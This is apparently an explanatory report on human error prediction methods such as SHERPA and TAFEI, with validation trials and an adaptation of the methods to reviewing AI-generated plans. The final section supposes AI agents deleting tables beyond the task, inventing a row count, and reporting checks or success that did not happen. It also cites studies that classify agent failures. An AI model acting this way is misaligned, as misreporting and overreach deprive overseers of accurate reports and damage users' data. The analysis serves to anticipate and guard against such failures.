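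A kettle redesigned with an automatic cut-off needs a new diagram, because the original has no state for a kettle that has boiled and cooled down. The user no longer has to be in the room when the water boils, so they may come back half an hour later and pour cold water.

### Possible moves that the matrix marks as impossible

To fill in a cell, Baber and Stanton ask only whether anything prevents the move, not whether a sensible person would make it. By this rule, several entries in the kettle matrix are wrong.

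The clearest cases are the moves from on to off and from heating to off, which Stanton and Baber mark as impossible. But a user can switch off a manual kettle before it boils. They might do so when the phone rings, come back ten minutes later, assume the water has boiled and make tea with it. The last move, from off to pouring, is legal in the matrix, so the analyst would find nothing wrong with it either.

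Stanton and Baber could reply that "off" means off with boiled water inside. Switching off early would then lead back to "filled". But that is one of the backward moves they left blank, so the error is still missing from their list.

The diagonal of the matrix, where a state leads back to itself, has a similar problem. Staying in the same state usually means that the user has left out the next step. Stanton and Baber count this as an error for a boiling kettle (F) but mark it as impossible for a filled one, although a user could fill a kettle and forget to switch it on. In the article's example of an analogue wristwatch, they do accept that the user can leave the watch in its current state by doing nothing, and they mark this as illegal.

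Some errors also lead to states that are not on the list. After error A, the kettle is on but empty. The matrix puts it in the same state as a filled kettle that has just come on, from which the next legal move is to start heating the water. If error F continues for long enough, the kettle will boil dry, and there is no state for that either.

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake. In the book chapter, Baber and Stanton analyse changing the date on a digital watch with four buttons. Of the 16 cells in their matrix, they mark five as legal moves, 11 as illegal and none as impossible, because the user can press any button at any time. But in their diagram, no single press takes the watch from showing the time to setting the date. That cell should have a dash, unless a cell can stand for several presses in a row, which would make the matrix much harder to interpret.

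The matrix is a good check that the analyst has considered every pair of states on the list, but it doesn't check whether the list or the answers in the cells are right. Its advantage is that a reader can see and challenge those answers, such as the dash between heating and off, whereas the error modes that Stanton left out of his SHERPA table are not visible.

### Whether to remove every illegal move

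Making illegal moves impossible can create problems for people with other goals. Somebody cleaning a kettle has to pour out cold water, which is error C, so they couldn't empty a kettle that prevented this error. Baber and Stanton advise analysing two to five goals that represent typical use of the product. Before removing a move that is illegal for one goal, a designer could then check whether it is legal for another.

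Baber and Stanton acknowledge that this aim conflicts with how companies design most consumer products, which typically let people make as many moves as possible from every state. They consider it debatable whether this flexibility is better than a smooth, error-free sequence, but they argue for the latter. They think designers favour flexibility partly because they lack detailed models of their users.

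Their main practical example is the London Underground's ticket machines. Baber and a colleague, Parker, analysed the machines with TAFEI and observed passengers using them, then proposed a design with fewer options in each state and a clearer order of steps. The Underground later replaced the push-button machines with touch screens, and Baber and Stanton report that TAFEI was a significant part of that work. The change shows that designers could use the method, but it doesn't show whether passengers made fewer errors afterwards.

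### Rewritable routines

A transition matrix shows that a user could make an error but not why they would. To explain such errors, Baber and Stanton, in *Rewritable Routines in Human Interaction with Public Technology*, propose that people plan only one state at a time. They contrast this with GOMS, a model of computer use in which a person follows a procedure they already know.

In their theory, a person looks at what the machine offers, compares it with the goal and chooses an action that seems to lead towards it. The person keeps a short record of the interaction in working memory, where it fades after about two seconds unless they update it. They overwrite the record when the machine changes state, which is why Baber and Stanton call these records "rewritable" routines. An interruption can disrupt the record, and so can a second option that looks just as relevant.

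The routines come partly from habit. For example, people usually turn a tap anticlockwise to open it, without thinking. Baber and Stanton call such habits global prototypical routines, and distinguish them from state-specific routines, which a person works out from how a machine looks at a particular moment. Someone using a mobile phone for the first time may press the picture of a raised handset to switch it on, because they lift the handset to start a call on an ordinary phone.

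On the Underground ticket machines, passengers had to choose a ticket before paying, as at a ticket office, but many tried to put their money in first, as at a chocolate machine. If the design allowed paying first, a matrix would show it as an illegal move. The theory also suggests that the cause is a habit from other machines, so covering the coin slot until the passenger has chosen a ticket would probably work better than adding another label.

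The theory also helps with errors that the matrix doesn't show. Baber and Stanton admit that their original method dealt well with slips, where a person does something unintended, but not always with mistakes, where the intention itself is wrong. They imagine a guest in a holiday home who fills the dishwasher after a heavy dinner, closes the door and presses "wash". The machine is still set for lightly soiled glasses, so the guest has to wash everything again. Each move was legal for the goal of loading and starting the machine. The guest may have assumed that the settings were the default, or been afraid that changing them would cause trouble, and each explanation suggests a different fault in the controls.

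The evidence for the theory is limited. In one small study, Baber and Stanton gave nine people blank outlines of CD players and asked them where they expected to find ten functions. At least seven people agreed on the position of the volume control on every layout, but agreement on the other functions varied between layouts. The study supports the idea that people have shared expectations about products, but it doesn't test whether they plan one state at a time or overwrite a two-second record.

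Baber and Stanton have also tried to predict how long people will take by giving each move a time and a probability. For the digital watch, they suggest assuming that a press takes 200 milliseconds and that the user has a 0.8 chance of pressing the right button. If a wrong press only meant trying again, the user would need 1.25 presses on average (1 divided by 0.8), which would take 250 milliseconds. In practice, a wrong press may also move the watch to another state, and the user then has to find the way back. In the model, novices are therefore slower because they have more errors to undo, not because they press buttons more slowly.

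### Why SHERPA diverges and TAFEI converges

Stanton and Baber call SHERPA a divergent method because the analyst attaches up to ten error modes to each action. They call TAFEI convergent because the analyst considers only moves between a fixed set of states and keeps those that are possible but don't serve the goal. In *Validating TAFEI*, they give this difference as the reason novices produced far fewer false alarms with TAFEI than with SHERPA.

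SHERPA's list gives 122 candidate errors for the kettle task, while TAFEI's matrix has 49 cells. A SHERPA table treats forgetting to take the kettle to the tap and taking it there but not opening the tap as different errors. Both leave the kettle empty, so if the user then switches it on, a TAFEI analyst records the same illegal move, A, in either case.

Grouping errors in this way also hides some of them. A half-full kettle and an overflowing one both count as "filled", so the matrix doesn't show that the user might put in too much water. A SHERPA analyst would find this error with mode A4. The TAFEI analyst could add an "overfilled" state, but only after thinking of the error.

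For the video recorder task, Stanton and Baber found 13 illegal transitions, which they reduced to six basic types of error. One type, switching the recorder off by accident, isn't in Stanton's SHERPA table because switching off is not one of the 17 steps. But the SHERPA table includes entering the wrong start time, which none of the six TAFEI types covers, because the recorder moves to the next state whether the time is right or wrong. Salmon and colleagues' review therefore includes the suggestion that using both methods may be better than using either alone.

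TAFEI also leaves out several of SHERPA's columns. The kettle table lists the move, the error and a remedy, but not probability, criticality or recovery. The matrix could still help with recovery, because users often correct an error by returning to an earlier state. For example, somebody who switches on an empty kettle can switch it off and fill it. Stanton and Baber left these backward moves blank, so an analyst who filled in the lower half of the matrix would also learn which errors the user could undo. A reviewer could draw up a similar matrix for an AI-generated plan, using the states of a database, for instance.

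### When a device has too many states

The analyst can find errors only among the listed states, so the list has to be complete. Listing every state soon becomes impractical for a large system. A device with 7 states needs a matrix of 49 cells, and one with 70 states needs 4,900. In 1998 Kirwan warned that the diagrams and matrices could become unwieldy even for moderately complex systems.

Baber and Stanton's imaginary dishwasher shows how quickly the number of states grows. It has five wash cycles, a pre-wash that is on or off, three detergent strengths, two settings for water quality and three for the finish, which makes 180 combinations. The door can also be open or closed, and the machine can be loaded or empty, and running or not. That allows up to 1,440 states and a matrix of about two million cells. Many combinations, such as running with the door open, should be impossible, but the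 analyst would have to confirm this.

Baber and Stanton's main answer is to analyse one goal at a time. Their diagram for loading the dishwasher and starting it without changing any settings shows only four states in full. The analyst ignores the rest of the machine unless another goal requires it.

This saves a lot of work, but it conflicts with the need for a complete list. In *Validating TAFEI*, Stanton and Baber call an exhaustive set of states very important. In their article on the theory, Baber and Stanton ask for the states that are "necessary and sufficient" to reach the goal. An error often puts the device in a state that the goal doesn't require, as when a kettle boils dry. An analyst who included only the required states would have no column for that state.

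In the digital watch example, Baber and Stanton included the "show date" display in the matrix because one press of the wrong button leads there, even though the user doesn't need it to change the date. As a compromise, an analyst could do this for every state that is one wrong action away from the path. The matrix would stay fairly small, but the analyst would still miss problems that arise only after two or more wrong actions.

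Their other answer is to nest the analysis, with one diagram for the whole task and a separate, more detailed one for any part that needs it. This keeps each matrix small enough to manage. In the kettle example, the move from empty to filled covers five steps. A diagram of that move alone could show the kettle under a closed tap, under a running tap, full under a running tap, and full with the tap closed.

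However, an error in one diagram may cause harm in another. Suppose the user fills the kettle, leaves the tap running and then switches the kettle on. The main diagram describes only the kettle, so every move in it is legal even while the sink overflows. To catch this error, the analyst would have to add the state of the tap to the main diagram, which would make the matrix larger again.

Nesting has had little testing on large systems. Stanton and Baber describe it as theoretically possible and mention an analysis of high-voltage switchgear in electricity substations as a first step. Most uses of TAFEI involve one person using one device in distinct steps. The method suits a ticket machine much better than a car, whose driver adjusts the controls continuously, or a control room, where several people share the equipment.

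Analysing a small device with TAFEI is manageable. People new to the method needed about three hours of training and another three hours to analyse a radio-cassette machine, about as long as SHERPA took. The analysis can't start until somebody knows the device's states. Researchers who considered TAFEI for studying pilots' errors found that no state-space diagrams existed for Boeing or Airbus aircraft, so they would have had to draw their own.

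## How well the predictions match errors people make

Researchers test an error prediction technique by comparing the errors an analyst predicts with the errors people make when they do the task. A predicted error that someone makes is a hit, a predicted error that nobody makes is a false alarm, and an error that people make but the analyst did not predict is a miss. The main trials have involved ticket machines, a chocolate machine and landing an airliner.

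### Buying a ticket on the London Underground

Baber and Stanton (1996), in *Human error identification techniques applied to public technology*, used TAFEI and PHEA (which they call SHERPA in later papers) to predict the errors that passengers would make at an Underground ticket machine, and compared the predictions with what passengers did in more than 300 purchases. They concluded that the predictions compared favourably with the observed errors, and that predicting errors took far less time than watching passengers.

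Baber and Stanton's later accounts of the numbers don't agree. They consistently report 15 types of error and say that TAFEI predicted ten of them, all of which occurred. Baber and Stanton credit SHERPA with predicting 12 of the 15, or 80 per cent, but in *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber say that passengers made only nine of those 12 errors. That would be 60 per cent, with three false alarms, if passengers made all 15 types. SHERPA therefore did better than TAFEI in the first account and worse in the second. In *Validating TAFEI*, Stanton and Baber credit expert users of TAFEI with 90 per cent, but ten hits would come to that only if passengers had made 11 of the 15 types. The papers also disagree on the length of the observation, which is 24 hours in one and 48 in another.

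Only two analysts made the predictions, both experts whom Baber and Stanton describe as the techniques' developers. The trial therefore shows roughly how well TAFEI can perform when the most skilled analysts use it.

*Error analysis of ticket vending machines* describes a separate London trial of another technique, Dialogue Error Analysis. The researchers inspected the machines and then observed passengers in two periods five years apart. The inspection had predicted much of the pattern of errors, although some errors remained unexplained. The observers sorted errors into categories taken from the inspection, which probably made the predictions and observations agree more closely.

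### Nine errors at a chocolate machine

Designers who might use these techniques are rarely experts in them, so Stanton and Baber also tested beginners. They asked 108 students, in three groups of 36, to predict the errors that people would make when buying a 24p chocolate bar with a 50p coin. All the students had a two-hour lecture and a video on human error. One group then had an hour's training in SHERPA and another had an hour's training in TAFEI, while the third relied on the lecture.

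The researchers observed 75 purchases without telling the buyers beforehand and saw nine types of error. Buyers pressed the wrong letter or number, for example, or forgot to take their change. The table gives the average results for each group:

| Group | Hits, out of nine | Hit rate | False alarms | Share of predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 2.8 | 31% | 1.8 | 61% |
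| TAFEI | 4.3 | 48% | 1.5 | 74% |
| SHERPA | About 6 | 68% | 15.4 | About 28% |

The last column is calculated from the averages, and the SHERPA row combines a hit rate and a false alarm count that Baber and Stanton report separately. They give a hit rate of 27 per cent for the group with no technique, slightly below the 31 per cent implied by its average number of hits. Stanton and Baber give TAFEI's hit rate as 39 per cent because their text refers to 11 types of error, but their tables and appendix use nine.

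Students with a technique found more of the errors, but the technique may not have been the reason. They had an extra hour of training and, unlike the students with no technique, a chart of every step in the purchase. Somebody who sees "pick up change" on a chart hardly needs a list of error modes to realise that a buyer might forget it. A fourth group with the chart but no technique would have separated the effect of the chart from the effect of the technique.

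Some of the false alarms may also be real errors that were too rare to observe. The researchers watched only 75 chocolate purchases because no new types of error had appeared after the 75th purchase at the ticket machine. But an error that one buyer in 100 makes has a 47 per cent chance of not appearing in 75 purchases. Of the 36 students using TAFEI, 13 predicted that a buyer would leave the chocolate behind. This counts as a false alarm because nobody did so while the researchers were watching, although some buyers must occasionally leave their chocolate behind.

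### The sensitivity index

Researchers usually combine hits and false alarms into a single score called the sensitivity index. The formula uses a fourth count, correct rejections, which are possible errors that the analyst did not predict and nobody made:

Hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

False alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections)

Sensitivity index = (hit rate + 1 − false alarm rate) ÷ 2

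The index runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. An analyst scores 0.5 by predicting every possible error, which makes both rates 1, or by predicting none, which makes both rates 0. A useful technique therefore has to score well above 0.5, and a score of 0.7 is weaker than it seems.

An analyst can also score well when most of the predictions are wrong. Suppose users make nine errors and the analyst predicts eight of them, along with 20 of the 200 possible errors that didn't happen. The hit rate is 0.89 and the false alarm rate is 0.10, so the index is about 0.89. But only eight of the 28 predictions were right, and a designer who trusted the score would spend most of the effort on errors that users didn't make.

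The score is so high because the 20 false alarms are few compared with the 200 possible errors that never happened. The score depends on that total, which somebody has to choose. If the total were 50, the same predictions would have a false alarm rate of 0.40 and a score of 0.74. For TAFEI, Stanton and Baber based the total on the number of cells in the transition matrix, and their four counts add up to 78.

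The TAFEI students scored 0.73 on their first attempt at the chocolate machine. SHERPA students scored between 0.73 and 0.76. The two techniques scored almost the same, although about three-quarters of the TAFEI predictions were right, compared with less than a third of the SHERPA predictions. With the same total of 78, the students with no technique would have scored about 0.64.

### Whether practice helps

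In a second experiment, 25 SHERPA users and 36 TAFEI users analysed the chocolate machine three times. Stanton and Baber tabulate the TAFEI results, with the attempts a week apart:

| | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of nine | 4.3 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| False alarms | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Sensitivity index | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The improvement in hits between the first two attempts was statistically significant, and the small rise in false alarms was not. But the students could look at the observed errors before analysing the same machine a second time, so they may have remembered the answers rather than become better at using TAFEI.

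If so, they did not remember them well, because on average they still missed more than three of the nine errors. The number of students who predicted that a buyer would push the flap too early rose from one at the first attempt to 14 at the third. But the number who predicted that a buyer would put in coins and walk away, which no buyer had done, also rose, from 11 to 19. Stanton and Baber decided not to test whether the skill transfers to a different machine, because they could not then have separated learning from differences in how easy the machines were to analyse.

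The SHERPA users improved in a different way. Harris and colleagues report that the users' hits and misses changed very little with practice, but they made fewer false alarms. This suggests that beginners who use SHERPA mainly need to learn which errors to leave out.

### What pilots said about landing an airliner

Harris and colleagues tested SHERPA on the automatic landing of a modern airliner, a more complex task than using a vending machine and one where errors can be more serious. The eight engineers mentioned earlier made their predictions twice, four weeks apart.

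Watching enough real landings to collect the errors would have been very slow, and accident reports rarely include such small mistakes. The researchers instead sent pilots at three UK airlines a questionnaire with 70 questions. It asked whether they had ever made a particular error on this type of aircraft, or knew of a colleague who had. The 46 pilots who replied reported 57 different errors:

| Error | Pilots who had made it |
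|---|---|
| Turned the heading knob instead of the speed knob | 78% |
| Had the wrong air pressure set | 46% |
| Turned the speed knob in the wrong direction | 39% |
| Did not monitor the glide slope, and found that the aircraft had not intercepted it | 39% |
| Did not lower the landing gear until somebody reminded them | 20% |

The most common error, reported by more than three-quarters of the pilots, was turning the wrong knob, as in the HEIST example. In a sample from their SHERPA analysis, Harris and colleagues rate its probability as medium and its criticality as high. HET fails a control only if both ratings are high, so the speed knob would pass. The questionnaire did not ask how often pilots made each error, and most may have turned the wrong knob only once or twice, but a certifier would probably still want to know how many had done it.

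The questionnaire gives better evidence about rare errors than 75 purchases do, because pilots could report any error they remembered from their time on the aircraft. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed. The researchers also based many of the questions on the task breakdown they gave the engineers. Pilots could add other errors, but they were more likely to report the listed ones, which favoured predictions made from that breakdown.

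The engineers' average score was 0.68 in the first round and 0.71 in the second. About 53 per cent of their predictions were right in both rounds, so they found more errors mainly by predicting more. In the second round, three of them had the same score:

| Engineer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of predictions that were right | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98 | 6 | 116 | 46% | 0.76 |
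| 6 | 74 | 30 | 51 | 59% | 0.76 |
| 8 | 71 | 33 | 42 | 63% | 0.76 |

Engineer 4 missed almost no errors but predicted 116 that no pilot reported. A certifier might accept that, since a missed error could cause a crash, and Harris and colleagues argue that extra false alarms are acceptable in a safety-critical industry if they bring extra hits. A design team with time to examine only 100 errors would prefer engineer 8's list. The index can't help them choose, because it gives the two rates equal weight no matter how serious the consequences of an error would be.

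### HET, SHERPA and who ran the trials

SHERPA's good reputation began with Kirwan, who compared six techniques in the early 1990s and ranked SHERPA first overall. (Harris and colleagues cite a chapter from 1990, and Kirwan published a detailed comparison in 1992.) His criteria included comprehensiveness, accuracy, consistency, usefulness and acceptability. Stanton and Baber are wary of such rankings because they may reflect the opinions of a few users, how plausible a technique looks, or people's familiarity with it. They want researchers to compare predictions with observed errors instead.

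In a later trial, 37 analysts used HET, SHERPA, HEIST or human error HAZOP to predict pilots' errors during an approach and landing. Stanton reports that the HET group made the most accurate predictions. Salmon and colleagues give the HEIST group the lowest scores of the four, 0.62 on the first attempt and 0.58 on the second. These scores are not far above the 0.5 that an analyst would get for predicting nothing.

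HET was designed for cockpits and SHERPA and HEIST were not, so the result doesn't show that HET is better in general. Harris and colleagues cite a comparison of the same four techniques as strong evidence that SHERPA is the best available, perhaps because HET was still new when they wrote.

Developers of the techniques ran most of these trials. Baber and Stanton tested TAFEI, Marshall helped to compare HET with its rivals, and Dallat tested Net-HARMS. Few others were interested in doing the work, but the developers also chose the tasks, trained the analysts and decided which predictions matched an observed error. The evidence for SHERPA is a little more independent, because its developer, Embrey, took no part in the ticket machine, chocolate machine or cockpit trials. Salmon acknowledges in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* that evidence of reliability and validity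 is still lacking for the newer techniques that cover whole organisations.

### Consistency and combining analysts

A technique is less useful if the result depends on who applies it or when. Inter-analyst reliability is agreement between different analysts, and intra-analyst reliability is agreement between one analyst's earlier and later work, although Stanton and Baber's *Error by design* swaps the two terms. At the ticket machine, the correlation between the two experts was about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. Beginners' repeated attempts were less consistent. For TAFEI users, the correlation was 0.46 between the first and second attempts and 0.67 between the second and third. For SHERPA users, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.65 at the chocolate machine and was about 0.7 in the cockpit study. The TAFEI figures compare the students' scores rather than their lists, so a student could predict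 different errors a week later and still appear consistent.

Because analysts differ, several researchers recommend combining their predictions. Harris and colleagues report that their engineers together predicted 52 of the 57 errors, with only four false alarms, for a score of about 0.9. This score can't be fairly compared with the 0.7 given above, because the two come from different counts. Each engineer's hits and misses add up to about 104 errors rather than 57, possibly because the individual tables count the same type of error separately at different steps. Harris and colleagues don't explain the difference. They counted a hit if at least one engineer had predicted the error. If they had counted false alarms the same way, the combined total would have been at least 27 rather than four, because every engineer had at least 27.

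Usability researchers have found the same problem with heuristic evaluation, in which reviewers judge a product against a short list of general principles. Cockton, Woolrych and colleagues, in *Changing Analysts’ Tunes*, note that it takes several reviewers to find a high proportion of the real problems, but adding reviewers can also produce a high proportion of false positives.

In the cockpit trial, Stanton combined predictions across techniques as well as across analysts. The combined predictions were better than those of the SHERPA, HEIST and HAZOP groups but not those of the HET group. He still recommends using several techniques and several analysts, although on this evidence an analyst assessing a cockpit would have done better with HET alone. The recommendation makes more sense for a new kind of task, where nobody knows in advance which technique will do best.

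Whoever combines the lists also has to decide how many analysts must predict an error before it counts. In the TAFEI students' first attempt at the chocolate machine, counting every error that at least one of the 36 students predicted captures all nine observed errors, but also includes at least three that no buyer made. Counting only errors that more than half predicted removes those three false alarms, but also four of the real errors, including pushing the flap too early, which only one student had predicted.

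## Which error modes carry over to AI-generated plans

An analyst using SHERPA treats the task breakdown as correct and asks how a worker might depart from it. That makes sense for filling a chlorine tanker, because engineers wrote the procedure and operators have followed it many times. An AI-generated plan usually has no such history, and it may do harm even when followed exactly. For each error mode, a reviewer therefore has to ask both whether the plan already contains the error and whether a person or program could make it while carrying out a sound plan.

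Errors in a plan and errors in carrying it out call for different remedies. A reviewer can have a faulty plan rewritten. If the plan is sound but its execution could go wrong, rewriting the step may not help, and the work may need a safeguard such as restricted access or a second check.

### Thirty-four questions about one plan

Suppose that a company wants to move its table of customers to a new database. An AI system proposes six steps, and an AI agent will carry them out. An agent is an AI system that can act by itself, usually by running commands or using other software, which developers call tools. The plan contains all five of SHERPA's classes of step, and the error modes for the six steps add up to 34. The table shows the ones that a reviewer might judge credible:

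| Step | Class and number of modes | Credible errors in the plan | Credible errors in execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Read the old table's structure and row count | Retrieval, 3 | R3: No instruction to find out which other tables depend on this one | R1: The agent assumes the structure instead of reading it; R2: It reads an old test copy |
| 2 Choose the target | Selection, 2 | None that a reviewer can judge yet, because the plan doesn't name the target | S2: The agent picks the test database |
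| 3 Copy the rows | Action, 10 | A2: Staff can still add customers during the copy | A3: The agent copies from the new table to the old one; A6: It copies into the wrong table; A8: It never runs the copy; A9: The copy stops part of the way |
| 4 Compare the counts | Checking, 6 | C2: Equal counts don't show that the contents match | C1: The agent makes no comparison; C3: It compares the old table with itself; C5: It counts before the copy has finished |
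| 5 Tell the support team | Information communication, 3 | I3: No instruction on what to tell them | I1: The agent sends no message; I2: It reports success although the counts differ |
| 6 Delete the old table | Action, 10 | A2: The deletion comes before anyone has used the new table | A4: The agent deletes the whole old database; A6: It deletes a table with a similar name; A8: It leaves the old table in place |

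This reviewer kept 20 of the 34 modes, five as errors in the plan and 15 as errors in execution. In the video recorder analysis, Stanton kept only about one in seven. Software rules out fewer errors than the recorder's buttons did. For example, an agent with permission to delete one table can often delete any other table it can name.

Another analyst would make some of these judgements differently, so here is why the other 14 modes are missing. Six of them would require the agent to run the wrong kind of command or comparison (A7 and A10 at steps 3 and 6, C4 and C6 at step 4), and a cautious reviewer might well keep them. S1 isn't credible if the copy can't start without a target. A copy that stops too soon (A1) or includes too few rows (A4) is the same error as an incomplete copy (A9). Deleting a table has no direction (A3), takes almost no time (A1) and in most databases either happens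 completely or not at all (A9). Misalignment (A5) doesn't apply to copying or deleting a table.

A conventional SHERPA analysis would probably miss the errors in the plan. If the old table has 10,000 rows at step 1 and staff add five customers during the copy, the new table might end up with 10,003 rows and the old one with 10,005. The agent would find a mismatch at step 4 without having made any mistake, and the plan has no instruction for handling it. If the agent went on to step 6, two customers' records would be lost. Equal counts wouldn't show that the copy was correct either, because a copy that put every phone number in the wrong row would still have the right number of rows.

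In step 5, the support team hears about the move only after the copy, so they will probably keep updating the old table until then. SHERPA can't code this timing error because it has a "mistimed" mode for actions and another for checks, but none for communication. Net-HARMS has a mode for mistimed communication.

The plan's worst fault is that no step switches the company's website to the new table, so the website will fail when the agent deletes the old one. A reviewer who checks the steps one at a time will miss this error, because omission modes such as A8 apply only to steps that are written down. To find a missing step, the reviewer has to ask the plan question about the goal instead: what else must happen before the company can do without the old table? THEA's question about sub-goals (G4) can also reveal the missing step, as can rebuilding the plan as an HTA, starting from the goal.

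### Sorting the 24 modes

Eighteen of SHERPA's 24 error modes need no change for a plan that software will carry out. Five need new wording because duration, timing, direction and amount work differently in software. The last, misalignment, is of little use outside physical work. The questions below are about errors during execution, but the reviewer can apply most of them to the plan itself by asking whether it already contains the error.

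| Modes | Use on an AI-generated plan | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A8, C1, R1, I1, S1 | As written | Could the agent leave this out? |
| A9, C2, R3, I3 | As written | Could it do only part of this? |
| A6, C3 | As written | Could it do the right thing to the wrong file, table or account? |
| A7, C4 | As written | Could it do the wrong thing to the right one? |
| A10, C6 | As written | Could it get both wrong? |
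| R2, I2, S2 | As written | Could it find, send or choose the wrong thing? |
| A1 Operation too long or too short | Reworded for duration | Could it give up before the work has finished, or carry on after it should have stopped? |
| A2 Operation mistimed; C5 Check mistimed | Reworded for timing | Could it start before an earlier step has finished, or rely on information that is out of date? |
| A3 Operation in wrong direction | Reworded for direction | Could it swap the source and the destination, or undo a change instead of making it? |
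| A4 Operation too little or too much | Reworded for amount | Could it change more records, spend more money or use wider permissions than the step needs, or too few? |
| A5 Misalign | Little use outside physical work | Does a person or a robot have to fit anything together? |

The new wording for timing focuses on order. An agent can start one command while another is still running, so the comparison at step 4 may begin before the copy has finished. Making the comparison wait for a signal that the copy has finished is safer than telling the agent to wait ten minutes, since a large table might take an hour to copy.

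*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) refers to a catalogue of 63 documented incidents with AI agents, which includes runaway loops, exhausted budgets and endless retries. A reviewer could code a runaway loop as "operation too long", the same error mode as a person leaving a tea bag in the cup for ten minutes. The tea bag spoils one cup of tea, but an agent that keeps repeating a paid request may run up a large bill before anyone looks. The reviewer should therefore limit the number of attempts and the cost as well as the time.

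If every value in a spreadsheet has slipped down a row, "wrong object" (A6) describes the error more clearly than a broadened "misalign" would. "Misalign" is useful in its original sense when an AI system writes a plan for people. A technician following an AI-generated repair procedure can fit a seal at an angle just as easily as one following a printed manual. For steps that people will carry out, all 24 modes can keep their original wording.

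The reviewer also has to sort the steps into classes, which is harder for a software agent's steps because the agent reads, checks and changes things mostly by sending commands. Nearly every step could count as an action, or as communication with a tool. Stanton faced the same problem when he classed entering a start time as communication with the video recorder. As with the driver's fuel gauge, the class depends on the goal, so counting the rows is retrieval at step 1 but part of a check at step 4.

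### Errors that are missing from the list

Even with the new wording, SHERPA has no good mode for several errors that an agent could make with the database plan. Other techniques supply some of them:

| Missing error | Example | PHEA | HET | HEIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated step | The agent copies the rows twice, so every customer appears twice | No | "Task repeated" | Partly: one question is whether the operator could lose their place |
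| Extra step | The agent also deletes two other tables that look unused | No | Only as "other" | Partly: an intruding action is among the causes |
| Invented fact | The agent reports a row count that it never looked up | No | No | Not in the published rows |
| Check reported but not done | The agent reports that the counts match without comparing them | No | No | Not in the published rows |
| Plan wrong from the start | Nothing switches the website to the new table | "Incorrect plan executed" | No | Partly: one table is about choosing a procedure |

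Repetition is the easiest gap to fill, because the reviewer can borrow HET's mode. Kirwan's HERA also has one, "action repeated". The reviewer should check for repetition at every step that changes something. Copying the rows twice could duplicate every customer, while reading the row count twice does no harm.

Extra steps are harder to predict. A task analysis lists what should happen, so an analyst who goes through it item by item has no place to record an action that isn't on it. This was less of a problem for a ticket machine, where a passenger could press only the buttons provided, than it is for an agent with broad access to a database. One solution is to ask at each step what else the agent could do with its access at that point. At step 6, the company might then decide to give the agent permission to delete one named table and nothing else.

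The nearest SHERPA mode to an invented fact is "wrong information obtained" (R2), and the nearest HET mode is "misread information". Both imply that somebody looked at a source. A clearer table name may keep an agent from reading the wrong table, but it won't keep the agent from making up a plausible count. A better remedy for that is to have the database record the count where the agent can't change it.

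A reviewer could code a falsely reported check as an omitted check (C1) followed by wrong information (I2), but those would be two separate rows, and here the combination is much worse than either error alone. Somebody else can do the check if the agent says it skipped it, but if the agent reports that the counts match, the support team has no reason to look and a chance of recovery is lost.

PHEA's two plan modes help with plans that are wrong from the start, but they don't show the reviewer what to look for. HERA's longer list, which Salmon and colleagues reproduce, is more useful here because it includes "plan termination failure". This mode covers an agent with no rule for when to stop, such as one that keeps copying and comparing because the counts never match while staff are still adding customers.

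### How often agents fail in these ways

Researchers have recently begun to classify the failures of AI agents, so this sorting can be compared with recorded errors. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, studied 170 failed runs in which agents served customers of an online shop, investigated faults in cloud computing services, worked on web pages and files, or did a mixture of jobs that included programming and mathematics. For each run, people identified the first failure from which the agent did not recover and assigned it one of nine causes.

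The published percentages are separate for each of four groups of runs. Converting them back into numbers of runs gives the totals below, with one run unaccounted for:

| Cause of the decisive failure | Runs | Share | Nearest mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misinterpreted a tool's output | 52 | 31% | HET's "misread information" |
| Agent departed from its instructions or a correct plan | 41 | 24% | A8 for a missing action; none for an extra one |
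| Agent lacked information, usually because the request was incomplete | 21 | 12% | R1 or I3 |
| Agent invented, altered or left out information | 17 | 10% | I3 for information left out; none for invention |
| Agent misunderstood the request and made a wrong plan | 13 | 8% | PHEA's "incorrect plan executed" |
| Safety rules or access limits blocked the agent | 10 | 6% | None |
| A connection or system failed | 8 | 5% | None |
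| No tool existed for the requested action | 6 | 4% | PHEA's "plan preconditions ignored" |
| Agent made an invalid request to a tool | 1 | 1% | I2 or I3, if the tool counts as the recipient |

SHERPA's list also doesn't cover the most common cause. None of its six checking modes describes a complete check of the right object that ends in the wrong conclusion. In one example, an agent looked up a T-shirt and reported that 11 options were available, which didn't match the information it had received. Similarly, an agent at step 4 could look at 10,003 and 10,005 and report a match. HET's "misread information" is the best available mode, and HEIST's questions about interpretation also apply.

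Multi-agent systems built on large language models (LLMs) have similar problems. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified failures in 1,642 recorded runs under 14 modes. Incorrect verification accounted for 9.1 per cent of the failures, and a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action for 13.2 per cent. An example of such a mismatch is an agent that writes that it will compare the two tables and then compares the old one with itself. SHERPA covers the wrong comparison (C3), but a reviewer who read only the agent's explanation would miss it.

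The evidence on misreading is mixed, though. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs under 26 labels, and misread tool output is among the rarest. Different tasks and definitions may explain much of the contrast with Barke and colleagues, who recorded one decisive cause for each run. A reviewer who can't tell which result applies to a new system should keep the question about misreading, because it takes little time to ask.

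The same researchers tested how many runs they needed to find all 26 of their labels. On average, a sample of 50 runs contained about 81 per cent of them, and a sample of 500 about 95 per cent. Even 2,000 runs did not always contain every label. A company that builds an error list from its own agents' first few dozen failures will therefore find most of the common types but may miss some rare ones.

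#### Wrong plans and poor execution

Barke and colleagues separate wrong plans from departures from the plan by asking whether the plan itself is correct, much as a reviewer does with the plan and execution questions. Departures caused about three times as many failures as wrong plans. On these figures, reviewers would find more errors with the execution question, which SHERPA analysts already ask, than with the new question about the plan.

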